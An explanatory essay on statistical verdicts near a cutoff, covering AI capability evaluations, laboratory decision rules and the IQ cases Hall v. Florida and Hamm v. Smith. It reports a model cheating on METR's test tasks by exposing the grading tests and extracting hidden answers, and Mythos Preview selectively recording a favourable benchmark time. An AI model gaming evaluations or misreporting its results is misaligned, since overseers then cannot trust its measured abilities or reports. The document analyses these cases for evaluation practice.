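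Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and participants. They estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a "typical" task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end by coincidence, since that outcome was the completion of three specific tasks rather than a single typical one.

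Pooling can change the direction of an estimate. For the three core tasks together, the raw count gave a ratio of 0.79, but the model gave 1.32 because it used results from individual tasks on which more people succeeded. This makes better use of sparse data, but it depends on the tasks being similar enough for results on one to be informative about the others. The researchers also chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it lacks the protection of pre-registration. Their other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which makes it less likely that the 1.42 estimate is the result of a lucky choice of model.

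The pooled estimate is compatible with no effect, a modest benefit or a doubling of success, and makes an improvement of much more than 2.6 times unlikely. It is too imprecise to support either "language models had no effect" or "language models raised success by 40%". The trial also doesn't show that the models helped with cell culture but not with the other tasks, because that would take a test of the difference between tasks, as in Gelman and Stern's example. The researchers tested four tasks separately at the 0.05 level without adjusting for the number of tests, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. If the models had no effect and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 19%.

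### Ruling out an effect takes a different cutoff

To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers must first decide what size of effect would matter. In an *equivalence test*, they set this in advance as a margin on either side of zero. The null hypothesis is that the true effect lies outside the margin. The researchers run two one-sided tests, one against each edge, and declare equivalence only if both are significant. At the 0.05 level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

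The second drug trial had an estimate of 10 points with a standard error of 10, so its 90% interval runs from about −6 to 26. If the margin is 25 points, the trial shows neither equivalence nor an effect, so it is inconclusive. A much larger trial might pass both tests. For example, an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 differs significantly from zero and is well inside a margin of 25.

A *non-inferiority test* uses only one edge. Researchers use it to show that a new treatment that is cheaper or safer than the old one is not worse by more than an acceptable amount. The same kind of test can show that a language model raises novices' success by less than some limit.

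These tests address the right question, but their cutoff is at the margin instead of at zero. With a margin of 27 points instead of 25, the second drug trial would have shown equivalence. Pre-registering the margin is therefore at least as important as pre-registering the test, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just beyond its end. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an improvement, so its main test had no such margin. Judged afterwards by its 95% interval, the trial would rule out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

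A trial planned to rule out a doubling would have to be much larger. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, it would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit on the ratio fell below 2. Ruling out a tripling would take about 145 per group, still nearly twice as many as took part.

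## Can choices of analysis move a result across the cutoff without new data?

On the same answers, the buyer's model scored 81% with equal weight per question and 78% with equal weight per subject, a gap that neither confidence interval covers. If the buyer repeated the test with 16,000 questions and the model did equally well in each subject, the 95% interval would be 80.4% to 81.6% with equal weight per question, entirely above the cutoff, and 77.2% to 78.8% with equal weight per subject, entirely below it. More data would make each verdict look more secure, but the two would still contradict each other.

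The buyer can settle this by finding out how often users ask about each subject. In the cases below, several analyses remained reasonable even after the analysts had studied the problem closely.

### A growth ratio of 1.86, 2.00 or 4.28

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains the test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company released only to selected partners. Among other things, Anthropic wanted to know whether its models had begun to improve faster.

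Anthropic first combined the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index, its own version of the public Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic then took its own models that had set a new high on the index, chose one as the break, and fitted one straight line up to the break and another after it. The growth ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

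Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break, and gives the range of ratios as 1.86 to 4.3. A set of notes on the card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes behind them:

| Model at the break | Index points a year before | Index points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
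| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

If the cutoff were a ratio of 2, the model would be just below it, exactly on it or far above it, depending on where the break is placed. Almost all of this variation comes from the later slope, which is based on very few models, while the earlier slope hardly changes. With the break at Opus 4.6, the only later point is Mythos Preview, which came out about two months afterward. If the later slope is roughly the rise between those two models, an error of one index point in either score would change the slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by nearly 0.4.

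To produce the error bars on the card's graph, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and drew a 95% interval around each model's score. Those intervals don't account for the choice of break. They also don't account for how the benchmarks were selected, since every refit draws on the same pool. Anthropic names that selection as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the new model's strengths. Anthropic also tried leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. In the section on method, it describes the ratio as relatively stable under such changes, but in the conclusion it describes the size of the bend as varying significantly.

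The choice of break affects whether growth counts as having doubled, but not the finding that it had sped up, because all three ratios are well above 1.

### What Anthropic's threshold required

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a capability threshold for automated AI research that a model can reach in either of two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or it could dramatically accelerate AI progress "for reasons related to the automation of AI R&D". The policy gives doubling as an example of such acceleration, but faster progress that came from more staff or computing power would not count, so a ratio of 2 was not itself the criterion.

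Anthropic therefore used the growth ratio as a rule-out evaluation. If progress had not sped up at all, AI could not have sped it up. Since it had, the company had to find out why, and it gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused a doubling:

- Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help.
- The ratio measures the progress that led up to Mythos Preview, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models.
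- In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive (the geometric mean of their answers), but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own turned out to be overstated.

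The interview evidence is the most direct, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is also the hardest to support in public because the details are sensitive. The timing point is sound, but it means the ratio cannot be used to clear Mythos Preview either, since the model's effect on its successors had not yet appeared. The productivity argument depends on an estimate of how much extra research output speeds up progress, and a different estimate would change the answer.

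Anthropic gave the most weight to daily use. Its staff had worked with Mythos Preview extensively, and the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The verdict depended on a judgement about causes, which has no confidence interval, rather than on the choice of break.

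### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

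The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It had to decide how to score those attempts, and it published the result of each option:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
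|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard rule's interval, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates, so a reader who saw only that interval would have no indication that a different scoring rule gives 71 hours.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model does within the rules, but it may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. If honest attempts would have succeeded some of the time, the correct estimate should lie between the two. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is over a year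 of continuous time. Discarding is still a normal choice. In its own tests of AI research skills, Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's attempts for cheating and other problems and excluded the flagged ones from the final scores.

METR did not compare the horizon with a cutoff in hours. If it had used a cutoff of 50 hours, the standard rule would have put the model's estimate and its whole interval below the cutoff, while either of the other two rules would have put the estimate above it. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and an estimate beyond 270 hours was far outside the range in which METR trusts the test.

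METR still had to say whether the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It judged that the model had not, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those scores came from OpenAI, so this part of the verdict was less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

### A price that rises or falls with the window

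In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) asked how fast the price of using AI models had changed, adjusting for improvements in the models. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, but a buyer may care more about the price of a completed task, and newer models often use more tokens per task.

Zhu estimated the price of a fixed level of capability by fitting a regression to several months of prices at a time, then moving this window forward a month and linking the changes. The length of the window is a choice. A longer window puts more data in each regression but delays the first result, so a 13-month window gives no results for the first 12 months.

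In the first version of the paper, Zhu followed a rule stated in advance and used a 7-month window for the price per task, because the series was short. The estimated price rose about 60% a year with that window but fell with a 13-month window. Zhu reported the fall but set it aside because it rested on five monthly changes and the rule required twelve.

A later revision updates both estimates. The 7-month window gives a rise of about 120% a year, and the 13-month window gives a fall of about 38%. (Zhu reports changes in logarithms, converted here to percentages.) This time Zhu describes the 13-month window as the pre-specified one, because it was the main choice for the price per token. So a window chosen in advance has now supported each direction.

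The 95% interval runs from a 15% fall to a 475% rise for the 7-month window, and from a 77% fall to an 86% rise for the 13-month window. Both intervals include no change, so the data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell. Zhu withdrew the original finding. The uncertainty arose mainly because Zhu had only a single measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

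The price per token is less uncertain, but it also depends on the analysis. In the first version, it fell by about 52% a year up to August 2026. Zhu then found that August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and that the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero. Ending the series in July reduced the fall to about 40% a year. A rule Zhu had set before looking at the August data would have kept that month, but Zhu overrode it and disclosed the change.

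The correction looks right, since a change of source is not a change of price. But it came after the result was visible, whereas Hong and colleagues made their changes while still blind to group assignments. Readers have to judge whether the reason is good enough, and they can do so only because Zhu reports the estimates for both end dates.

The index also depends on which benchmarks measure capability. Six of them showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in price shrank from about 40% a year to about 29% and was no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates was not itself significant, as in Gelman and Stern's example.

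### Running every defensible analysis

Instead of defending one analysis, a researcher can run all the reasonable ones. Steegen and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as *multiverse analysis*. As *IPMAN* (2026) recounts, they meant all the data sets that result from different reasonable ways of processing the raw data, but many researchers now include the choice of statistical model as well. It works as follows:

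1. State the question and the cutoff precisely. Any choice that would change the question doesn't belong on the list. Once the buyer knows how often users ask about each subject, only one weighting is left.
2. List every decision in the analysis and the defensible options for each, with a reason for including each option.
3. Combine the options in every way that makes sense. Three windows and two ways of treating sellers make six analyses, and the number grows quickly. One worked example in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) has 960 combinations, which include three kinds of text classifier and two kinds of regression.
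4. Run them all, and record the estimate, its interval and the verdict each time.
5. Report the share of analyses on each side of the cutoff, and which decisions move a result across it.

Simonsohn and colleagues added the *specification curve*, which plots the estimates from smallest to largest above a grid marking the options that produced each one. If all the estimates at one end share an option, that option is probably responsible. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) applies this to ten published papers, and the grid under each curve shows the three decisions that most often overturned the published result.

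Zhu's table of pre-registered analyses is a small example. Six of them test whether the price per token fell significantly. They cover three windows, each analyzed once ignoring who sells a model and once allowing for some sellers charging more than others.

| Window | Period covered | Yearly change, ignoring sellers | Yearly change, allowing for sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | July 2024 to July 2026 | −27% (−55% to +20%) | −24% (−49% to +21%) |
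| 13 months | January 2025 to July 2026 | −39% (−58% to −10%) | −45% (−59% to −22%) |
| 25 months | January to July 2026 | +6% (−28% to +62%) | +11% (−23% to +58%) |

The verdict is "significant" in both analyses with a 13-month window and "not significant" in the other four. The treatment of sellers never changes it, so any dispute about the verdict is about the window, and in particular about the period measured, since a longer window leaves fewer months to measure. The price may have fallen in 2025 and then levelled off, in which case the differences between the three rows would partly reflect the different periods they cover.

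Zhu lists 15 pre-registered analyses in all, and the others vary the mix of input and output tokens, the benchmarks and the handling of measurement error. The estimated price falls in 13 of the 15, and the fall is significant in 8. The conclusion that the price fell is therefore fairly stable, but whether the fall is significant depends on the choice of analysis.

For a pass-fail decision, where the verdict changes matters more than the full range of estimates. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) separates these two aims and proposes mapping which sets of choices give the same outcome and where the boundaries between those sets lie. For the Mythos Preview ratio, such a map would combine the three breaks with several selections of benchmarks and show which combinations put the ratio above 2. Anthropic has published ratios for the different breaks, but not for different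 selections of benchmarks.

### The list is also a choice

The share of analyses on each side of the cutoff depends on which analyses are counted. Two of Zhu's 15 analyses change minor technical settings and give almost the same result as the main one, a fall of 38% or 39% a year. Without them, the significant analyses go from a small majority (8 of 15) to a minority (6 of 13). Adding more variants of the 13-month analysis would raise the share again. A researcher could get nearly any share this way using only defensible analyses.

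*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many or poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. For example, an option that throws away most of the data will usually give non-significant results whether or not the effect is real, and those results count as much as the results of a better analysis. Fixing the list of options before seeing the results, as in pre-registration, stops people from adding options to get a particular share of significant results, but it doesn't make the list complete or give each option the right weight.

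AI systems let a researcher generate hundreds of analyses with little effort and report the one that passes. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis reached different conclusions using defensible methods, much as teams of human researchers have done. Their conclusions could also be steered, and the paper recommends publishing the exact prompts alongside the code and data. AI agents can also select favourable results without being asked. When a user asked Anthropic's Mythos Preview to speed up some code, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

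### The analyses are not independent evidence

If 15 independent studies each had a 5% chance of a false significant result, 8 or more would be significant less than once in a million times. Zhu's 8 significant results are much weaker evidence than that, because all 15 analyses use largely the same prices. If those prices happened to be unusual, many of the analyses would be wrong together. For the same reason, 8 significant results out of 15 do not mean a 53% probability that the price fell. Likewise, the probability of a doubling is not two thirds just because two of the three Mythos Preview ratios are at least 2.

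Researchers disagree about whether to draw a single conclusion from the whole set of analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues intended the specification curve to allow a joint test. A researcher alters the data so that no real effect remains, for instance by shuffling which patients count as treated, then reruns every analysis, and repeats this many times. If the real data give a larger number of significant results than nearly all the altered data sets, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test accounts for overlap between the analyses because every altered data set goes through the same ones.

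*IPMAN* finds that this aim conflicts with that of Steegen and colleagues, and reports that most scholars prefer to use a multiverse to learn which analytic decisions matter. A joint test also provides less information than most pass-fail decisions require. It can show that some effect probably exists, but Anthropic already knew that growth had sped up and needed to know by how much and why.

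## How do laboratories and courts decide when a reading is close to the limit?

A testing laboratory usually has to give its customer a single verdict, even when the reading is close to the limit. To avoid arguments afterwards, the laboratory and customer agree on a decision rule before the test. Courts also decide cases that depend on a measurement near a limit, but they have fewer agreed rules.

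The international standard for testing laboratories recognises that no single rule suits every test, as Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* explains. The main overview is *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) from UKAS, the British accreditation body, adds worked examples.

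### Moving the acceptance limit

Suppose the legal limit for a contaminant is 10.0 units and a laboratory gets a reading of 9.8. Its standard uncertainty, which is what measurement scientists call the standard error of a reading, is 0.2. If the laboratory knew little about the sample beforehand and the errors are normal, then

chance that the true value is over the limit = 1 − Φ( (10.0 − 9.8) / 0.2 ) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

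Simple acceptance, which makes no allowance for measurement error, passes the sample. It would also pass a reading of exactly 10.0, where the risk of wrongly passing the sample is 50%.

Under *guarded acceptance*, a reading passes only if it meets an acceptance limit stricter than the legal limit. The gap between the two limits is the guard band. To keep the risk at or below 5% for every sample that passes, the guard band must be 1.645 × 0.2, or 0.33. The acceptance limit is then 9.67, so the reading of 9.8 fails, although the sample has an 84% chance of meeting the legal limit.

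*Guarded rejection* puts the margin above the limit, so the sample fails only if its reading is above 10.33. This leaves at most a 5% chance that a failed sample was within the limit.

| True value | Chance of a pass, simple acceptance (10.0) | Guarded acceptance (9.67) | Guarded rejection (10.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 (within the limit) | 99.9% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 9.8 (within the limit) | 84% | 26% | 99.6% |
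| 10.1 (over the limit) | 31% | 1.6% | 87% |
| 10.4 (over the limit) | 2% | 0.01% | 36% |

Guarded acceptance almost eliminates false passes but fails a sample with a true value of 9.8 about three times in four. Guarded rejection almost never fails that sample but passes most samples with a true value of 10.1.

Neither guard band makes verdicts more repeatable. With an acceptance limit of 9.67, two tests of a sample whose true value is 9.67 disagree half the time. The advantage is that a wrong verdict at that value fails a good sample instead of passing a bad one.

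The best width for a guard band depends on the consequences of each error, but many laboratories use a standard multiple of the uncertainty. According to OIML, a common choice is the *expanded uncertainty*, usually twice the standard uncertainty. ISO 14253-1, a standard for the dimensions of manufactured parts, made this its default. In the example, a guard band of this width would put the acceptance limit at 9.6 and the risk of a false pass at no more than 2.3%.

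That is stricter than 95% confidence requires, because only errors in one direction can cause a false pass. Shakarji and Phillips (2015), in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, describe a proposal to base the ISO 14253-1 guard band on the 95th percentile of the errors instead, which would usually make it about 82.5% as wide. For the contaminant, the acceptance limit would move from 9.6 to 9.67, and the greatest risk of a false pass would rise from 2.3% to 5%. A sample that read 9.65 would then pass instead of failing.

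### Who benefits from a poor instrument

Simple acceptance does not itself penalise an imprecise measurement, so UKAS requires laboratories that use the rule to limit their uncertainty as well. In one example, a vehicle passes a 2,200 kg weight limit if the reading is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. This cap makes a vehicle well over the limit unlikely to pass, though it does not reduce the 50% risk at the limit. A vehicle that really weighed 2,300 kg would pass only about 2% of the time, compared with about 31% at a laboratory with no cap and a standard uncertainty of 200 kg.

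OIML has a similar safeguard for checking measuring instruments. The expanded uncertainty may be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument. Some electrical laboratories instead control their equipment, environment and staff training closely, then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible.

With guarded acceptance, an imprecise measurement hurts the producer. If the standard uncertainty for the contaminant doubled to 0.4, the acceptance limit would fall to 9.34 and more good samples would fail. A producer who pays for a better test can therefore sell more of its output. With guarded rejection, a less precise test helps the producer because more samples pass.

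Police speed checks show why authorities accept this. OIML considers a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed and a limit of 100 km/h. A ticket may lead to a court case, so the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. This takes a margin of 3.09 standard uncertainties:

ticket speed = 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

A driver measured at 105 km/h was probably speeding but gets no ticket. If the radar's uncertainty were 4%, drivers would get tickets only from about 114 km/h, so they would benefit from a less accurate radar.

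The same source applies guarded rejection to nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that occurs naturally in some animals. The limit is 2.00 µg/L. In the example, a laboratory measures ten prepared samples and finds a standard deviation of 0.20 µg/L. Because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the laboratory multiplies it by 1.83 instead of 1.645, then adds the result to the limit. It treats an animal as suspect only if the reading is at least 2.37 µg/L, and then runs a confirmation test.

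Anti-doping rules follow the same pattern for substances with a numerical threshold. A laboratory reports a violation only if the reading exceeds a *decision limit*, which is the threshold plus a guard band. The guard band allows for measurement error in the athlete's favor, so some athletes slightly over the threshold escape a penalty.

### Verdicts between pass and fail

Using both guard bands gives four possible verdicts. In the contaminant example, a reading up to 9.67 is a pass, from 9.67 to 10.0 a conditional pass, from 10.0 to 10.33 a conditional fail, and above 10.33 a fail. The reading of 9.8 is a conditional pass, which means that the sample probably meets the limit but the laboratory can't say so with 95% confidence.

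A rule that allows conditional verdicts gives the customer more information than a plain pass or fail, but the customer still has to decide whether to use the material. Unless the contract specifies what to do after a conditional verdict, the parties may treat a conditional pass as a pass, which amounts to simple acceptance. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* allows for inconclusive results but explicitly gives no rules for acting on them.

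A laboratory can also use a third verdict to specify the next step. In one UKAS example, a pressure must not exceed 120 kPa. The item passes if the reading is 120 kPa or less and fails if it is above 130 kPa, provided the expanded uncertainty is at most 2 kPa in both cases. Otherwise the verdict is "Retest". The retest range lies entirely above the limit, so this rule mainly prevents false fails.

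Unless the customer asks for a verdict, a laboratory can also report just the measured value and its uncertainty and leave the decision to the customer. This works well for a customer who knows what the material is for and can judge the risk, but less well for one who only wants to know whether the material is legal.

### The risk for one item and the average over all items

So far, risk has meant the chance that the verdict on a particular sample is wrong, given its reading. A manufacturer may care more about the proportion of wrong verdicts across everything it makes. OIML calls the first *specific risk* and the second *global risk*, and the two can differ greatly.

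One of its examples is a machine that makes resistors. Each should have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, and about 90% do. The manufacturer tests them with a meter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms, and uses a guard band of 0.02 ohms at each end. Out of 100 resistors, the expected results are:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | 83 | 7 |
| Does not meet it | 1 | 9 |

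About 1% of the resistors the manufacturer ships are out of specification, compared with 10% if it shipped them all untested. But 7 of the 16 that fail the test meet the specification.

The 1% figure is an average over all the resistors that pass, and it is low because most of them read well inside the limits. A resistor that reads 1,500.18 ohms, exactly at the acceptance limit, has about a 16% chance of being out of specification. The chance would be 31% based on the reading alone, but the machine makes more resistors near 1,500 ohms than near the specification limits, so a high reading is often partly due to error.

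The choice between these risks affects how wide the guard band must be. For example, a ball-bearing manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its output to pass wrongly. The limit on a bearing's unwanted sideways motion is 2 µm, and the standard uncertainty is 0.25 µm. An acceptance limit of about 1.7 µm achieves this on average. Keeping the risk to 0.1% for each bearing, judged on its reading alone, would require an acceptance limit of about 1.2 µm, and more than a quarter of all bearings would fail.

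A manufacturer can reasonably use the average error rate because it sells thousands of bearings and can replace the bad ones. That rate would rise if the machine wore out and produced more bearings close to 2 µm, because the same acceptance limit would let more bad ones through. A low average error rate doesn't mean that the chance of error is low for a driver or defendant whose own reading is near the limit.

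For a given production process, moving the acceptance limit reduces either false passes or false fails only by increasing the other, but a more precise measurement can reduce both. In an OIML example that uses simple acceptance, reducing the standard uncertainty from an eighth to a fortieth of the permitted range cuts false passes from about 0.1% to 0.04% of all items, and false fails from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether the better instrument is worth buying depends on its price and on how much the errors cost.

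### Hall v. Florida and the test's standard error

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars the execution of people with intellectual disability, but it left the states to decide how to identify them. Alabama, for example, requires a defendant to prove an IQ of 70 or below, serious difficulties with everyday life (*adaptive deficits*), and the onset of both before age 18, according to the opinions in the Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026).

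A person's "true IQ" is the average score they would get over many independent tests. Psychologists call the standard error of an individual's score the *standard error of measurement*. If it is 3 points, someone who scores 72 has about a 25% chance of having a true IQ of 70 or below, judging by that score alone.

Florida's courts ignored the measurement error in IQ scores. They required a score of 70 or below before they would consider any other evidence of intellectual disability. Hall, a death row prisoner, had seven valid scores between 71 and 80, so he could not present his other evidence.

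In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court found two faults in this rule. Florida treated the score as conclusive when experts would also consider other evidence, and it relied on a scientific measurement while refusing to recognise that the measurement was imprecise. The Court ruled that if a score's error range includes 70, the defendant must be allowed to present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits.

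In the terms of measurement science, the ruling added a third verdict to a two-verdict rule. When a score falls in the borderline zone, the court looks at more evidence. The ruling did not raise the cutoff to 75 or spare everyone in that zone, and Hall still had to prove that he was disabled.

Justice Alito dissented. Among other objections, he pointed out that the Court had not specified which confidence level to use for the error range or how courts should weigh several scores. He also argued that a defendant who thinks a test was flawed can ask the court to disregard it.

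Joseph Smith, the prisoner in *Hamm v. Smith*, later scored 74 on a test, with a 90% interval of 71 to 78 and a 95% interval of 70 to 79. Only the 95% interval includes the cutoff of 70, so the choice of confidence level could determine whether that score alone ends the case.

In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied *Hall* to another score of 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had discounted the lower part of the range because the defendant might have been depressed during the test and had a motive to do badly. The Court ruled that such additional sources of error cannot narrow the range. Statistically, good evidence that something had lowered a score could justify moving the whole range up, but a mere suspicion makes the true IQ less certain.

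### Hamm v. Smith

Smith committed a murder in 1997, and an Alabama court sentenced him to death. Over about 35 years he took five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five scores are above 70, but the error range for the 72 extends down to 69.

The federal trial court called Smith's case a close one. After hearing from three experts and considering his school records and ability to live independently, it found it more likely than not that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court upheld that finding in 2023. The Supreme Court set the decision aside in 2024 because it was unclear whether the appeals court had relied entirely on the bottom of the range for the lowest score. The appeals court replied that it had considered all the evidence together and upheld the finding again.

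The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the combined effect of several scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without answering that question, saying it should not have taken the case. The vote was 5–4, according to News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026). Despite that headline, the Court did not rule on whether the lower courts were right. It left their decision in place, which effectively spared Smith, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner’s life* (2026) reported.

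Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, explained the dismissal. The parties agreed that the Constitution does not prescribe one formula for combining scores. No expert at the trial had used any of the methods that Alabama now proposed, and no lower court had compared them. She also defended the trial court's approach, quoting advice from a psychology handbook that clinicians should look at the 95% interval for each score and interpret the whole set using clinical judgment.

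Justice Alito, in dissent, argued that lower courts needed guidance and could use a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. Without clear criteria, he warned, a defendant's life would depend on which expert the judge believed. Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

Much of their disagreement comes from the burden of proof. Alabama requires the defendant to show that an IQ of 70 or below is more likely than not. If a court has only one score and the errors are symmetrical, this is the same as simple acceptance, because the true IQ is more likely than not to be 70 or below only if the score is 70 or below, however large the standard error. *Hall* can therefore help a defendant with a score of 72 only if other evidence counts towards the finding.

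Sotomayor held that it does, because clinicians judge intellectual functioning from how a person lives as well as from test scores. Alito held that, under *Moore*, details about a person's life cannot show where the true IQ lies within an error range. He objected to the trial court's reliance on facts such as Smith's lack of a bank account and his difficulty buying groceries. The two justices disagreed partly about what the court was trying to determine. Such facts are weak evidence about a test score, but they may be good evidence about whether a person has the disability the score is meant to detect.

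### What five scores can and cannot show

If each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging five scores reduces the standard error to 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. Smith's average is 74.6, which is 3.4 standard errors above 70. On those assumptions, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is only about 0.03%, compared with 25% based on the score of 72 alone. The dissenters' best argument is therefore that five scores above 70 are much stronger evidence than one.

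The calculation fails if the tests share an error. The Court warned in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners repeatedly administer in the same flawed way, can produce similar scores each time. If s is the standard deviation of each test's own error, b that of the shared error and n the number of tests, then

SE of the average = √( s²/n + b² )

Taking more tests reduces only the first part. The table assumes an average of 74.6 and s = 3, and compares a case with no shared error to a case where the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Nobody has measured the shared error in Smith's tests, so the second case is only an illustration.

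| Number of tests | SE with no shared error | Chance that the true IQ is 70 or below | SE with a shared error | Chance that the true IQ is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6% | 4.2 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.03% | 3.3 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.7 | almost 0 | 3.1 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.3 | almost 0 | 3.0 | 6% |

With a shared error of this size, going from 5 tests to 100 would hardly change the answer. Smith's five scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which suggests that the random errors were small. This doesn't rule out a shared error, which would have moved all five scores together without spreading them out. However, the shared error would have to be larger than in the table for these scores alone to make an IQ of 70 or below likely, so Smith's case depended on the other evidence.

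Relying on one extreme score is harder to defend, because the most extreme of several scores is probably the one with the most error. If a person has a true IQ of 75 and each test has a standard error of 3, the chance that one score's range, taken as 3 points either side, reaches 70 is about 25%. With five tests, the chance that at least one range reaches 70 is about 77%. Alito gave the example of a defendant with eleven scores from the 80s up to 100 and one of 71. Under a rule that relied on one extreme score, the case would have to continue because of the 71.

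Using only the highest score, one of the options Alabama suggested, creates the opposite bias. A person with a true IQ of 68 who takes five tests has about a 77% chance of scoring above 70 at least once. Alito cited psychologists who consider higher scores more reliable, because tiredness, anxiety and deliberate failure lower scores while nothing comparable raises them. But he also assumed that scores form a bell curve centred on the true IQ, which would make a score as likely to be too high as too low. If errors mostly lower scores, the usual error ranges are also wrong.

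A composite score raises a different problem. To calculate one, an expert adds up how far each score is from 100 and divides by the amount that such totals vary in the population. Because few people score very low on every test, the composite for someone who does is lower than the average of their scores. If every pair of Smith's tests had a correlation of 0.8, an assumed figure, his composite would be

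100 − 127 / √( 5 + 20 × 0.8 ) ≈ 72.3

Here 127 is the total number of points by which his five scores fall short of 100. The table compares this with other methods. The intervals for the average and the composite assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Method | Result for Smith | 95% interval | Does the interval include 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 72 | 66 to 78 | Yes |
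| Median | 74 | not calculated | – |
| Average | 74.6 | 72.0 to 77.2 | No |
| Composite, correlation 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 | Yes |
| Highest score | 78 | 72 to 83 | No |

None of the methods gives an IQ of 70 or below as its best estimate. Alito would let a court reject a claim on IQ alone under any of his three methods, but under different conditions. A median only has to be above 70, provided that the 95% intervals for all the scores overlap, and Smith's median of 74 is high enough. For a composite, the whole interval has to lie above 70, and under these assumptions Smith's does not. If the correlation were 0.95, the composite would be about 74.1 and its interval would lie above 70. Whether the composite would let a court reject the claim therefore depends on figures that nobody presented at the trial.

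The professional association for intellectual disability told the Court that when all of a person's scores are low, the true score may be even lower, and attributed this to regression to the mean. But regression to the mean normally raises the best estimate of a low score, towards the population average of 100. The association's conclusion makes more sense if it describes a composite score, which measures how unusual the whole set of scores is.

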